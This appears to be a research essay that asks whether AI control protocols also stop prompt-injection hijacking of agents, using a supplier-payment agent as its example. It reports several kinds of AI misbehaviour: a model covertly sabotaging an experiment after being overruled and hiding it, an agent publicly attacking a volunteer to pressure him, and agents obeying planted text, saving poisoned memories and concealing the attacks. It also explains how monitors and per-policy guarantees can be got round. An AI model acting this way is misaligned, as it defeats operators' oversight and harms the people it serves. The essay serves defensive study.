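# Do safeguards built for misaligned AI models also stop hijacked ones?

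## Misaligned agents, hijacked agents and the safeguards around them

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work out of an AI system that may be working against the people who run it. Its main product is the control protocol, a set of checks and limits around an AI agent, designed to prevent serious harm even if training has left the agent with aims that conflict with its operator's. Control researchers assume that the agent might have such aims and study what the protocol would still catch, rather than trying to show that the agent is loyal.

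Computer security specialists also distrust these agents, because outsiders can hijack them. An outsider can plant text in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may obey it as if the user had written it. Specialists have called this prompt injection since 2022. It can make an agent do the wrong thing even when the model's goals don't conflict with its operator's. A company that runs an agent faces both misalignment and prompt injection, and would rather not build separate safeguards for each.

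### What an agent is, and how text reaches it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools.

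In practice an agent is a language model running in a loop. The software around the model sends it a block of text, and the model's reply includes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or searching for an invoice. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide the tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something.

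Suppose a company has put an agent in charge of paying its suppliers. The agent can read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up purchase orders and the bank details on file, and send payments. In a routine case, it opens an email from a paper supplier, finds an invoice for £18,400, matches it to an order, and calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The agent only reads information until the last step, which moves money. Nobody approves each payment, because the company bought the agent to avoid that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that when an agent acts autonomously, people find it harder to intervene before a failure does harm.

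When the agent opens the email, the body of the message goes into the same block of text as the company's standing instructions and the clerk's request to pay what is due. CAISI explains in a January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, that current agent designs generally require combining trusted instructions and outside data in one input.

Older software had a version of this problem, and it has a good fix. If a web form passes a visitor's text to a database, the visitor may be able to insert a database command, an attack known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine can never run the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models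 may never get an equivalent, because a model doesn't process commands separately from other text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Developers label the text by wrapping each part in tags that mark it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning, a tool's output and so on, and they train models to give tool output no authority. These labels are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes a passage to. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they gave one model a conversation about gardening in which every part was tagged as the user's. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning,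 the classifiers still assigned an average probability of 85 percent to the model's reasoning and 2 percent to the user.

The same team found that, across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this kind of confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. So the model seems to identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. That is a poor basis for handling money because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger.

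Every supplier email the accounts agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written or altered. This includes emails from honest suppliers, because nothing in the agent's input reliably sets them apart.

### One wrong payment, two explanations

Suppose that on Friday the £18,400 goes to an account that does not belong to the paper supplier.

In the misaligned version, the supplier's email is genuine and the bank details on file are correct, but the model sends the money elsewhere because doing so serves an aim it picked up in training. A model is misaligned when its own learned aims lead it to act against its operator, with no outsider involved.

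In the hijacked version, the model has no such aim. A message in the morning's mail contains an instruction telling the agent to send this payment to a new account, and the model follows it. A hijacked model is a benign model that carries out an outsider's aim because of text the outsider placed in its input. This technique is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent writes the malicious text.

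The company's bank statement looks the same whether the agent was hijacked or misaligned. If someone deletes the planted email before the agent starts work, a hijacked agent pays the right account, but a misaligned agent still diverts the money.

The same payment could have other causes. The model may misread a digit. The finance director may ask the agent to divert the money, and the agent may comply. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, call this harmful compliance, and reserve the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. A fraudster may send a forged invoice with a false account number but no instruction to the agent. This might fool a human clerk just as easily, and Kim and colleagues list it separately, as malicious data injection. Or someone may have tampered with the model in training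 and left a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A backdoor puts an outsider's aim inside the model itself, so the model doesn't fit neatly into either the misaligned or the hijacked category.

Researchers can hijack agents on demand, at rates that depend heavily on the test. There is less evidence for misaligned agents, which act on motives of their own, and it comes mostly from simulations. In one scenario run by Lynch and colleagues, the lead of a fictional research project had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Only one of the eleven other models in the scenario did anything covert, in a single run.

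Those figures don't measure how often a deployed agent would behave this way, because the researchers looked for situations that would produce bad behaviour, and Gemini said it suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. They do show that a commercial model can work against its operator and hide it without an outsider prompting it. Lynch and colleagues also cite an incident outside the laboratory. After a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal. That is very different from an accounts agent stealing, but the possibility of such theft is no longer a purely philosophical worry.

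Organizations define misalignment differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" for any consequential action outside the agent's intended scope, including one that a prompt injection caused, so hijacked agents count as misaligned. In its request for information, CAISI distinguishes attacks through adversarial data, deliberate backdoors, and "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives. CAISI's division is more useful because it separates hijacking from misalignment, which is necessary for asking whether a safeguard against one also works against the other.

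### The confused deputy and the disloyal insider

Security engineers had a name for the hijacked agent's problem, the "confused deputy", decades before such agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

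Every component worked as its designers intended. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file in that directory, since some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. It cannot rely on a list of forbidden names either, because somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The problem, Hardy concludes, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It gets some of its authority from the user who runs it and some from the system that licensed it, and it has no way to specify which authority it is using when it opens a file. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and nobody could give it one for the billing records without already holding that capability.

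The accounts agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The company gave it the right to send payments. Whoever wrote the planted email has no such right and uses the agent's, so the bank receives a payment request with valid credentials. David C makes the same comparison, but argues that while engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and operators can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

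A misaligned agent resembles a disloyal insider, such as an accounts clerk who embezzles. The Frontier Model Forum also counts agents inside an organisation as potential insider threats. Like the deputy, the clerk has legitimate authority and valid credentials, but nobody has tricked the clerk, who knows which payments are crooked and can choose a quiet day to make them. Hardy's remedy, which lets the compiler mark whose authority it is using, works because the damage to the billing file was unintended. An embezzler given the same tools would use them to embezzle. An embezzler also leaves no outsider's message in the mailbox for anyone to find.

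### The safeguards and their names

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "control" in its glossary as any monitoring of a system after its creation, with intervention where needed. Control protocols are narrower, because their designers plan for an agent that may be hostile. Three kinds of safeguard matter most here. In monitoring, a second system reads the agent's activity and scores how suspicious it is, so that the operator can hold or stop whatever scores high. In rewriting, a model revises or redoes the agent's proposed output before it takes effect, in the hope of removing anything harmful. In budgeted human review, people inspect a limited share of the agent's actions, called the audit budget, and decide what to do about each one. Operators can also add sandboxes and permissions, which restrict what the agent can reach.

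Control researchers usually write about "untrusted monitoring" and "trusted editing", where the adjective describes the model that checks the agent's work. A trusted model is one that people judge unlikely to be misaligned, often because it is too weak to scheme effectively. An untrusted model is one that nobody can confidently judge this way, and it may be a second copy of the model inside the agent. In untrusted monitoring, a possibly misaligned model scores the agent's work, while in trusted editing a weaker but presumably aligned model rewrites it. "Untrusted editing" is not a usual term, but it would mean that a possibly misaligned model, such as another copy of the agent's, rewrites the work.

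None of this shows whether a model is vulnerable to prompt injection. A small, old model may have no worrying aims and still follow any instructions in the emails it reads.

Monitors are already in commercial use. OpenAI's monitor, described in *Misalignment monitoring*, reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as transfers of sensitive data, and can stop the conversation for some types of request. It runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval. If the accounts agent ran under a monitor like that, the £18,400 might be gone before the monitor flagged a problem, and stopping the agent would not recover the money. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, so comparing safeguards requires more than one measure.

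### Measuring a safeguard

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two rates can differ widely because an attacker can make many attempts at the same task. If each malicious email had an independent 5 percent chance of working, an attacker who sent 25 would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks against one agent, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt at each task to 80 percent with 25. For a misaligned agent, the attacker is the model, and the rate is the share of its attempts at harm that get past the safeguard.

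The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that a check wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, a company that makes 2,000 honest payments a month would have 20 of them held up. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the unclear boundary between safe and unsafe instructions. For example, real suppliers also email the accounts agent to say they have changed banks.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the safeguard in place. The other two figures can be misleading without utility, because a company could reduce the attack success rate to zero by blocking all payments.

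*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) proposes limits that an agent cannot reach or switch off, and gives three reasons for them: adversarial input can influence an agent, the agent can be misaligned, or it can simply be incorrect. These are good reasons to have limits, but the same limit may not work equally well in each case. Control protocols in particular rest on assumptions about an adversary inside the model. If a protocol can stop an accounts agent from stealing, will it also stop an honest agent from being tricked into paying a thief, and which of those assumptions must hold for it to do so?

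## What changes when the adversary is outside the model

Control researchers start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the agent. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) describe the version that Google DeepMind uses for agents working inside the company. They assume that at least one highly capable model is hostile, and that all its running copies are hostile too, pursue the same goal whatever their tasks, and do their best to coordinate and avoid oversight. They don't think any current model is like this, but they assume it because overestimating an agent is safer than underestimating it.

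An outsider who emails the accounts agent fits almost none of this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The sender of a planted email has no access to the company's systems and typically knows only what anyone could observe from outside. For a model whose harmful aims came from its own training, Chu lists the attacker's position as "none". Chu calls this the "agentic insider threat", by analogy with employees who pass every security check but have a subtly wrong idea of what the organisation wants.

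The table compares the misaligned model of the pessimistic picture with a typical hijacking by email.

| | Misaligned model, as control researchers assume it to be | Model hijacked by email |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the harmful act | The model | The outsider |
| What the attacker knows | Everything the agent reads, and perhaps internal documents from its training | Mostly public information, though the outsider can often rent the same model and study it |
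| What the attacker wants | One goal, which all copies share | Often money or data, but each outsider wants something different |
| When the attacker can strike | At any step of any task, including after a long wait | When the agent reads the planted text |
| Whether copies act together | Yes | Only the copies that read the text, though one mailing can reach many |
| How long the influence lasts | As long as the model is in service | Until the task ends, unless the text gets into the agent's memory |
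| How the attacker learns from failure | Badly, since one failure can expose every copy | Easily, by rewording the email and sending it again |

Phuong and colleagues trust models below a certain capability level because such models are incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning. But a hijacked model doesn't need to do that reasoning, because the attacker has already done it. For example, the attacker's email can supply the account number for a fraudulent transfer.

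The outsider's ignorance does help the company, because a misaligned accounts agent may learn which payments get a second check, while an outsider has to guess. But the outsider knows that the company's mailbox is real, whereas a misaligned model may never be sure that it isn't in a test. Phuong and colleagues count that uncertainty among the defender's advantages.

The largest practical difference is probably how much harm an imperfect monitor lets through. Suppose a monitor catches one attempted theft in three, and the company withdraws a misaligned model the first time the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability p, the expected number of thefts before the first catch is (1 − p)/p, so the model succeeds twice on average before it is withdrawn. All its copies share the same weights, so one catch is evidence against every copy. When the monitor catches a hijacking,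 however, the company learns only about one email. It blocks the sender, the outsider opens another address, and if there are 100 attempts, about 67 succeed.

### When protection carries over

There is a short argument that a good enough control protocol already covers both adversaries, so separate safeguards may not be necessary despite the many differences between them.

A policy, in the sense the argument needs, is any rule that takes everything an agent has read so far and produces its next action, perhaps with some randomness. Embezzling is a policy, and so is doing the job properly. Write H(π, S) for the expected harm when an agent follows policy π with safeguard S in place. Suppose the designers of S have shown that

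H(π, S) ≤ ε for every policy π the agent could follow,

where ε is a loss the company can live with. Now take a benign model and add planted text x to its mail. The model will behave in some way or other, and that behaviour is also a policy. Call it π_x. The designers' result holds for every policy, so H(π_x, S) ≤ ε as well.

The company doesn't need to know what x contains or why it worked on the model. Picking x at random from a thousand texts doesn't help an outsider, because the expected harm is then an average of a thousand numbers, each at most ε.

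Some simple safeguards do give a guarantee of this kind. If the bank refuses to send more than £5,000 a day from the agent's account, the company can't lose more than £5,000 a day through that account, whether the agent is stealing, obeying a thief or misreading digits. (It can't pay the £18,400 invoice in one go either.)

The argument depends on several things staying the same when the adversary changes, including the safeguard itself. The designers proved their result for S, with a monitor that reads the inputs they expected. If the monitor also opens the supplier's email to check that a payment makes sense, it reads the planted text too. The company then has a different safeguard, S_x, and nobody has proved anything about it. The clerk who reviews flagged payments may also open the email and believe it.

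So the planted text must reach the rest of the system only through the agent. A misaligned agent can also write text for the monitor to read, for instance in a payment's reference field, and a guarantee that covers every policy has to allow for that. The original guarantee therefore still applies if planted text reaches the monitor only because the agent copied it out. It doesn't apply if the text reaches the monitor by another route, or if the outsider acts on the company directly, for instance by telephoning the clerk or altering a shared list of suppliers.

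H must also count the harms that the outsider wants to cause. Suppose the designers of the accounts agent's safeguards counted only money sent to the wrong account. An outsider who gets the agent to email the company's price list causes no harm by that measure, so the guarantee still holds but doesn't limit the harm. If a new measure of harm never exceeds k times the old one, the guarantee becomes kε, but no such k exists for a harm that the old measure scored as zero. This is a problem for control protocols because their designers usually have catastrophes in mind. Phuong and colleagues list loss of control over AI systems, sabotage of safety research and immediate damage to the company or the public, and concentrate on the most severe cases of each. A company that tuned its safeguards to a list like that might miss a harm as small as one diverted invoice.

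An agent's permissions determine what a policy can do. If the designers tested an accounts agent that could only read supplier records, and someone later lets it edit them, the test result no longer applies to either adversary. An outsider can also give the agent access that its designers assumed it lacked, without anyone at the company changing a setting. For example, a planted email might contain a working password for a supplier's online portal.

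The last condition concerns how often attempts occur, because ε is always a loss per unit, such as an email or a month. Suppose the accounts agent is guaranteed to cause an expected loss of at most £2 for each email it handles. At 2,000 emails a month, the expected monthly loss is at most £4,000. A misaligned agent is mostly limited to the emails that arrive, but an outsider can send more. Another 20,000 emails would raise the monthly limit to £44,000 without violating the guarantee on any single email. The guarantee per email may also fail if it depends on human reviewers, who would have eleven times as much mail to cover. And if the designers calculated a monthly loss by assuming that the company would withdraw the model after first catching an attempt, they assumed a limit on attempts that doesn't apply to an outsider.

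Chu's survey appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model's weights, its memory, its tools and the governance around it, and argues that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof is that if a defence reads only one kind of data, and the attacker's payload appears only in another, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack.

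This is correct, but nearly true by definition, and it doesn't undermine the argument above. A successful attack has to change what the agent does at some point. A check on outgoing payments can flag £18,400 going to an unfamiliar account without access to the email, whichever layer the instruction came through. Chu's result is a good warning about filters that inspect a single kind of input, but it has little bearing on safeguards that check the agent's actions.

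### Why a good test score is weaker

Apart from hard limits like the bank's, hardly any safeguards come with a proof that covers every policy. Researchers usually rely on a test in which a person or a model plays the misaligned agent and tries to get harmful actions past the safeguard, and they report how often this works. The result estimates H for the policies they tried, which π_x may not resemble. Someone playing a misaligned accounts agent will probably act patiently and discreetly, whereas a hijacked agent might send the whole balance to a stranger because an email told it to. Such a blunt theft may well be easier to catch, but the test doesn't measure that.

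More testing of the same kind doesn't close the gap. If a safeguard stops all 300 attempted thefts in a test, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials). But that bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those 300.

A defence's measured strength can change a lot when the attacker changes method. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested written instructions telling an assistant not to save memories at the request of a document. Against one carefully optimised set of these instructions, attacks aimed at Kimi K2.6's conversational behaviour planted a false memory in 6.2 percent of attempts. When the researchers repeated their search for an effective attack and gave the attacker access to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6 percent. A company that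 had seen only the lower figure would have thought its defence was strong.

The carry-over argument does not work in reverse either. Suppose someone has shown that a safeguard keeps expected harm below ε for every text an outsider could plant. The result covers only the policies that such text can induce in a particular benign model, and a misaligned model may follow others. Many defences against prompt injection also work by changing the text the model reads. A filter that strips instructions out of emails can make a benign accounts agent much safer, but it does not stop a misaligned agent that would cause harm without those instructions.

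One could fairly object that an outsider with the right text might talk a model into almost any behaviour, so a safeguard that looks only at the action and withstands every planted text has withstood nearly every behaviour. The objection does not apply to the filter, or to training a model to disregard instructions in emails, because both work by preventing the bad policy from arising.

### Poisoned memory

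Deleting the planted email before the agent starts work was supposed to separate the two explanations for the missing £18,400, because a hijacked agent would then pay the right account. The test becomes unreliable once the agent has persistent memory, which stores notes it can read in later sessions. Suppose an email in April leads the accounts agent to note that the paper supplier has changed banks. In June the agent reads the note and pays the wrong account. June's emails would contain nothing wrong, and deleting them would not change the payment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone.

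Chu classifies attacks by the gap between when they are planted and when they cause harm. The harm may come at once, later in the same session or in a different session, and some attacks aren't tied to sessions. Attacks through memory are hard to detect because saving a note and reading it back both look routine, and neither session contains evidence of both. Chu's survey sorts 116 papers by layer and timing, which gives 144 entries because some papers fit in more than one place. Only 9 entries concern slow-acting threats beyond a single agent, in agent-to-agent coordination, the tool ecosystem or governance. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact count is uncertain. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that work across sessions.

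Pulipaka and colleagues have since run a large test of this. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker can't see the model's weights, system prompt or stored memories, and is absent from the later session. The team made 700 cases by pairing attackers' goals with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 cases the goal was to influence later conversations, for example by recording a brand preference that the user doesn't have. In the other 200 it was to make an agent take an action, such as uploading exported files to an address chosen by the attacker.

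The researchers first measured how often six models saved the false memory. They then took 400 of the goals and opened new sessions without the document, so the attack could continue only through memory. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. On related agent tasks, the models acted on the memory in 60 to 89 percent of cases.

That range overstates the risk because it leaves out the chance that the earlier steps fail. For these sessions, the researchers put the false memories into the store themselves to compare models on equal numbers of them. They also measured the whole sequence for five of the models. The next table gives the results, in percent, for related agent tasks in which a separate model chose which memories to load.

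| Model | Saved the false memory | Loaded it later, if saved | Acted on it, if loaded | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 |

The final column is the product of the other three. For GPT-5.5, 0.79 × 0.987 × 0.833 is 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 3 false memories in 100 attempts but acted on all three, so nearly all of its protection came from not saving them. On unrelated tasks, the whole attack succeeded at most 5 percent of the time with any model. A false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the current task, as a note about a supplier's new bank would if the agent were handling accounts.

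The rates also depended on the software around the model. In another arrangement, a separate memory manager decided what to save instead of the assistant. It saw the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document with the planted text. For goals that involved an action, this cut the rate of false memories for GPT-5.5's users from 91.5 to 46.5 percent. The manager still saved false memories because the assistant often repeated enough of the planted text in its reply.

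Outside the simulations, the team tested previously successful attacks on live chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because these attacks had already worked, the figure shows that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is.

For a company that relies on the carry-over argument, memory is a problem mainly because one email can cause a new attempt in every later session. Memory can also break the condition that planted text reaches only the agent. If the monitor treats the agent's notes as company records, it will find a plausible reason for the payment in them.

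Like an outside attacker, a misaligned agent can use memory to influence another agent. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) considers a misaligned agent that can't achieve its goal in the current session, so it writes the goal into memory or a file. A successor with no misaligned aims of its own may read the entry and act on it when the opportunity comes. The successor is then in the position of a hijacked model, except that the text came from an earlier agent instead of an outside attacker. Control researchers who assume that every copy is hostile have already allowed for this, because their assumption covers the successor whatever its own aims are.

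### Backdoors

An attacker may need to tamper with very little training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. Chu cites work by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples let an attacker manipulate a model's predictions with trigger phrases. Chu also cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove triggers a model had already learned.

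Suppose the accounts agent has a backdoor, and the trigger is an ordinary-looking invoice number. If the email containing that number is deleted, the agent pays the right account, so the deletion test suggests hijacking. But the email contains no instruction that a filter could find. To fix the problem, the company has to replace the model.

A safeguard that limits the harm from every policy also limits the harm from a backdoored one, unless the safeguard has the backdoor too. If a company uses a second copy of the same model as its monitor, the monitor will have the same backdoor. Two different models could also share a backdoor if their developers trained them on the same poisoned data. The attacker is otherwise less flexible than someone who sends emails, because the hidden behaviour is fixed once training ends and the attacker can then choose only when to trigger it.

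Chu classifies dormant backdoors both as a supply-chain attack and as a form of the agentic insider threat, which is supposed to have no attacker. The overlap is understandable, because a company looking at a model's behaviour may be unable to tell whether a hidden trigger got there by accident or design, but it makes the category less useful for choosing a safeguard. Chu also argues that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This follows from defining the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in every evaluation, so it is not evidence that such agents exist or that tests miss most misaligned models.

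### Agents that steer other agents

Suppose the company adds a second agent, which sorts the mail and writes summaries for the agent that makes payments. A planted email hijacks the mail sorter, which then writes in its summary that the paper supplier has changed banks. The payments agent pays the new account, as the outsider wanted, without ever reading the outsider's email.

Digital signatures on messages between agents would not prevent this, because the summary really did come from the mail sorter and its signature would be valid. Chu makes this point about attacks that spread from one agent to the next, where the attacker needs no access to the channel between them because the compromised agent passes the attack on in its normal messages.

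The guarantee H(π, S) ≤ ε then has to cover both agents at once. If the designers tested the payments agent on the assumption that the mail sorter was honest, the result doesn't apply when an outsider controls the mail sorter. Assuming that all copies of a hostile model conspire helps here, because designers then have to consider several agents going wrong together. But the mail sorter might not count as hostile. Sorting mail is easy, so the company would probably use a small, cheap model, which could be weak enough to count as trusted under Phuong and colleagues' rule.

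Agents can also influence one another without an outsider's help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation influenced one another through a shared message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated.

An adversary can influence an agent without giving it instructions. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that persuasive text unrelated to an agent's task can change how the agent behaves afterwards, and that the effect varies with the model and the persona it has adopted. A filter that looks for commands would miss such text, but a limit on the agent's payments would apply whether or not the text was recognised.

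Cases like these also make misalignment harder to define. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a model that leaves training with largely benign motives, picks up a harmful goal during deployment, and passes it on to other copies through shared code, memory files or prompts. The essay calls this the most plausible near-term route to a consistently hostile model, though still quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning. Its real-world example, the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, shows the spread of an odd trait, but hardly a strategic one.

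An accounts agent that went wrong in this way would resemble a hijacked one in one respect, because a fresh copy with a clean memory would pay the right supplier. But there would be no outsider to block, and testing the model before deployment might have found nothing because the harmful goal did not exist yet.

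## How often agents are hijacked, and what the tests assume

A tester can check whether an outsider could hijack the accounts agent by putting an email in its mailbox and seeing where the money goes. There is no equally direct test for a goal that a model might pick up on its own. Companies, governments and independent researchers have tested for hijacking on a large scale, and their reported attack success rates range from zero to more than 90 percent. Even for a single product, attacks can fail every time in one test and succeed most of the time in another, depending on who attacks it.

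### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition to hijack 13 AI models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

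Each of the 41 scenarios opened with an agent partway through an ordinary task. The participant filled in one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled a marketing email in the same inbox and had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 18 scenarios, the agent had tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it worked on code, and in the other 8 it used a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

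Participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Users mostly read an agent's final reply and skip the long log of its actions, so an attack that leaves no trace in the reply may go unnoticed. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply on questions such as whether it revealed the attack. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both checks.

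The table shows the most and least robust models. The figures leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent did harm and hid it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent did harm, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Success rate per attempt, tool use | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Success rate per attempt, computer use | 1.1% | 16.2% |
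| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The second row matters more than the first for the accounts agent, because a company that loses money to a thief has still lost it even if the agent admits the payment in its report.

Across all the models, hijacking attempts succeeded 4.82 percent of the time in tool use, 3.13 percent in computer use and 2.51 percent in coding. The overall rate was 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 1.0 and 1.3 percent for the two smaller Claude models. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but with only 13 models the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on a test of hard science questions, yet their hijacking rates differed by nearly a factor of two. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods affect robustness more than a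 model's capability does.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and Anthropic's models performed best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so nobody could deliberately go easy on Claude.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such texts may exploit shared weaknesses in how the models follow instructions.

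Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a stranger emailing a company has to guess. The organisers also had developers switch off any filters normally used with the models.

Calling these rates an "upper bound" still seems too strong, because they average over all participants, including beginners, and include clumsy first tries. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same information could well succeed more often than the average.

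### Attacks written for the target

CAISI showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. It tested an older model, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent handles office work, travel, chat or banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI then worked with a UK AISI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, to write new attacks using some of the office tasks. They tried these attacks on other office tasks they had held back, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

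Both tests used the same model, which had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target company.

Something similar happened in August 2026 with Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that runs an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

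All 720 of the firm's attempts failed, which is evidence that the success rate is low. By the rule of thumb for tests with no successes, it is below about 0.4 percent, or below about 4 percent if the ten runs of each scenario count as one test. Neither limit applies to Rehberger's attack, which was of a different kind.

infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes another case from 2026, in which Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub with one family of planted texts. They needed only the ordinary features of GitHub, a site where programmers share code and comment on it. The result fits the competition's finding that attacks carry over from one model to another.

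Rehberger and Guan's team are researchers who published their findings. Their attacks prove that products on sale are vulnerable, but don't show how often criminals try the same thing.

### Figures for newer models

Developers publish their own hijacking figures in system cards, the documents of test results that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has some of the most detailed figures. It includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the benchmark's makers chose because they worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 percent and 20.0 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as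 the public gets them, so Anthropic's filters can't explain the gap.

Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 in September as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark, and had released Mythos 5.2 by November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give a rate.

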